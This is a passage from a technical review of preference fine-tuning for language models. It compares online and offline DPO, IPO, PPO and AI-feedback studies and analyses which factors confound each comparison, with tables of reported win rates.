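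The original dataset was also hard to improve on, probably because the SFT model had trained on every response in it, both preferred and rejected. This training made the dataset similar to data sampled from the starting checkpoint. The main comparison is therefore largely between data that matched the policy at the start of training and data that continued to match it as it changed.

Tang and colleagues ran these experiments on T5 models, which they acknowledge were not among the strongest models even in 2024. They expect the general pattern to carry over.

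### When the loss changes as well

In the test with only preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. How much a policy gains from current responses can therefore depend on the loss. Timing mattered a lot for IPO but little for this simpler loss, where the variety of the responses seems to explain more of the gap.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues treat on-policy sampling and the loss as separate factors. They wanted to explain why some earlier studies found online reinforcement learning important while others found offline or purely supervised methods sufficient. They focus on the "negative gradient", the part of the loss that makes rejected responses less likely. DPO on a fixed dataset has a negative gradient without on-policy sampling, while the reverse is true of a method that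 samples from the policy and imitates only the best samples.

According to the paper, either ingredient makes training "mode-seeking", meaning that the policy concentrates its probability on the best responses instead of spreading it over all acceptable ones. Supervised training on a fixed dataset of good responses has neither ingredient, so a comparison of online DPO with this kind of training changes both at once.

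Tang and colleagues mention one condition from this work: online training has no clear advantage when the responses with the highest reward are already well represented in the offline data. Suppose labellers like summaries of about 40 words best. If the dataset contains many such summaries, a policy can learn the preference from them. If nearly all its summaries have 100 words or more, the policy would have to generate shorter ones before they could be rewarded.

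*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares two complete methods, DPO and PPO, which differ in their responses, labels and loss. Adding iterative DPO to such a comparison helps separate the effects of these differences. Iterative DPO uses the same loss as DPO, so a gap between those two comes from the data. A gap between iterative DPO and PPO could come from the loss or from how often each method generates new responses.

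In the paper's example of the weakness that HyPO addresses, a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still give 90% of its probability to a response that the reference model never generates. PPO can't reach this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. Computing that penalty requires samples from the policy but no labels, so part of any advantage PPO has over DPO could come from unlabelled samples.

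Comparisons between two online methods have similar problems. For example, He and colleagues report that their method, Direct Advantage Regression, outperforms online DPO with a language-model judge. In their method, the judge scores responses instead of choosing between two, and the policy trains with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, so both the form of the labels and the loss differ from online DPO.

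### A critic stronger than the teacher

Guo and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L a role only in the online arm. Some of the gain could therefore come simply from involving a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this possibility for a related procedure:

1. A base model learns from a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. The teacher is GPT-3.5, the source of the answers in the popular ShareGPT dataset.
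2. For each remaining prompt, one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model form a pair. A critic, GPT-4 or Claude, chooses the better one.
3. The fine-tuned model trains on these pairs with DPO.

For most of the base models, preference training on GPT-4's feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate above that of supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by 10 percentage points or more. GPT-4 had contributed only to the preference stage, so the gain could have come from using a stronger model rather than from preference training. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tried supervised training on GPT-4's answers without the feedback, which matched or beat the full procedure for every base model. Adding GPT-4's feedback to a model already trained on GPT-4's answers brought no significant further gain.

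Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher. They conclude that it clearly beats supervised training only if the base model is strong and the critic is more capable than the teacher.

This procedure never refreshes its responses, so the experiment doesn't compare online with offline training. But it suggests adding an arm to Guo and colleagues' study in which PaLM 2-XS would learn directly from summaries that PaLM 2-L wrote. If that arm did as well as online DPO, there would be little reason to generate responses during training.

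GPT-4 was both the critic and the judge of the finished models, so the evaluation might favour models that learned to imitate GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model can need more computation to compare than to write, because it has to read both answers first.

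### Different results for different starting models

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, changed the source of the responses and kept most other things the same. Every run used DPO and prompts from UltraFeedback, and PairRM labelled all the pairs. In one kind of training, the responses came from the UltraFeedback dataset, where several other models had written them. In the other, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt. The team trained each model twice in a row, in all four possible orders. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent and with a correction for length:

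| Responses used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

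After one training run, Llama-3 had gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the dataset. Zephyr had gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the dataset. Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own responses. The order also made a large difference for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% when the dataset came first and 22.2% when its own responses did.

The results for Phi-2 are weak evidence. If each of the benchmark's 805 prompts counted as a win or a loss, a win rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and most of the differences for this model are less than twice that. The differences for Llama-3 and Zephyr are much larger.

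Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about what the label source prefers and benefits from varied responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits from high-quality ones. They think Llama-3 was in the second stage before the experiment began, which is plausible because it had been through RLHF, while Zephyr reached that stage after training on the dataset and Phi-2 never reached it.

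To check that the cause wasn't simply whether the policy had written its own data, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3:

| Responses | Gain for the starting model | Gain after training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| From Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Llama-3's responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but their effect followed the same pattern as that of Zephyr's own. Some of the apparent benefit of on-policy data must therefore come from other properties of the responses. In the second stage, Zephyr's own responses still led to scores about 4 points higher than Llama-3's did, so which model wrote the responses may matter too.

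The argument about variety is less convincing. Sun and colleagues measure what they call diversity by the average difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. That shows how differently a model rates the two responses in a pair, so a dataset could score highly even if all its preferred responses were nearly identical.

They also propose a test for deciding which data to use. For each prompt, PairRM compares two responses from the policy with two from the dataset, which makes four comparisons. If the dataset's responses win more often, the model should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses. The policy's responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2 before training. (A caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of the wins, but the method and the conclusions make sense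 only if it is the policy's share.)

With DPO, the test selected the better data in all but one of 15 cases, three for each of five models. The exception came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses, when the test selected more of them but training on the dataset improved the model more. The test failed more seriously with the SLiC loss. Llama-3 had reached a win rate of 28.9% after training on the dataset, and the test then selected the model's own responses, which reduced the win rate to 12.7%.

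These results don't contradict those of Tang and colleagues, because the two papers use "on-policy" differently. Sun and colleagues use it loosely, for responses that the policy generated once before each training run of about 480 updates. In Tang and colleagues' online arm, the policy generated new responses at every update. Zephyr might have gained more from its own responses if Sun and colleagues had kept refreshing them during training.

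### What changed in each comparison

In the table, "no" in the responses column means that the same kind of author wrote the responses in both arms, even if the texts differed.

| Comparison | Responses | Label source | Number of labels | Refresh schedule | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: online and offline DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues: large and small judge | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
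| Guo and colleagues: judge and reward model | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline IPO | Yes | Yes, but with the same underlying preferences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues: original and shuffled order | No | No | No | Order only | No | No |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*: PPO and DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues: GPT-4 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic | Yes | Yes, since only the second arm has labels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
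| Sun and colleagues: own responses and dataset, one training run | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Three of the comparisons have arms that are usually called online and offline (the first, fourth and sixth rows). In each, the arms differ in at least five of the six factors.

### Pooling two results that share a word

Suppose two papers both report that online training beats offline training. In the first, both arms use the same stored responses, but the offline arm uses old labels from a small reward model, while the online arm has a strong language model label each batch during training. The online arm wins 70% of comparisons. In the second, the same frozen reward model labels everything, but the offline arm trains on responses from the starting checkpoint, while the online arm trains on responses sampled from the current policy. The online arm wins 54% of comparisons.

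A review averages the two and concludes that online training wins about 62% of the time. But one paper measured the effect of a better labeller and the other the effect of newer responses, so the average doesn't estimate the effect of anything that a team could do:

- A team that already has the strong judge, and wonders whether to generate responses during training, should look at the second paper and expect something like 54%.
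- A team that can't generate responses during training but could replace its labels should expect something like 70%.
- A team that wants to do both has no direct evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 70% and 54% correspond to score gaps of 0.85 and 0.16. If the gaps simply add up, the combined win rate is about 73%.

The effects might not be additive, since new responses may help more when the judge scores unfamiliar text more accurately than a frozen reward model does.

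In this example, a careful reviewer might notice the gap between 70% and 54% and look for a reason. If both papers had reported 62%, the review would seem more reliable because its sources agreed, even though the papers would still have measured different things.

Published papers sometimes summarize evidence in a similar way. Tang and colleagues cite their own work, the study by Tajwar and colleagues, and the comparison of PPO with DPO as evidence that on-policy sampling is important. The last is weaker evidence than the other two because the loss changed along with the sampling. Sun and colleagues cite three papers on iterative DPO as signs that on-policy sampling has potential. In one of them, the paper on Direct Nash Optimization, GPT-4-Turbo judged all the responses and wrote some of them.

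### Is the effect of the whole package enough?

A practitioner might reply that nobody deploys a sampler without a labeller. A team choosing between DPO on a public dataset and online DPO with a strong judge needs to know which produces the better model. Guo and colleagues compare these directly, while an experiment that replays shuffled data tests a procedure no team would use. Measuring effects separately can also mislead, because they may not add up to their combined effect.

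This is a good argument when the team's options closely match the two arms. It would be unreasonable to reject the 63.74% on TL;DR just because the experiment can't isolate which part of the method is responsible for it.

The argument is weaker when a team can afford only part of the package or has different models. Generating responses takes computing time, and each label from a strong judge may cost money. If most of the gain comes from the judge, a team could relabel its existing dataset and skip the generation. If any use of a stronger model would bring the same gain, supervised training on that model's answers could be cheaper still. A result for the whole package can't rule out either possibility.

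Results for a particular package of training choices also go out of date faster than explanations of those results. Teams would no longer choose PaLM 2-L as the judge, so the exact win rate now matters less than whether the advantage depended on the judge being much stronger than the policy.

Researchers can report the combined effect of all the changes and still add one or two runs that change a single part, starting with the most expensive part. Guo and colleagues did this when they replaced PaLM 2-L with a smaller judge. In that run, online training scored 3.41 and offline training scored 3.46. Without this result, a team whose best judge is no larger than its policy might have expected a clear improvement from online DPO.
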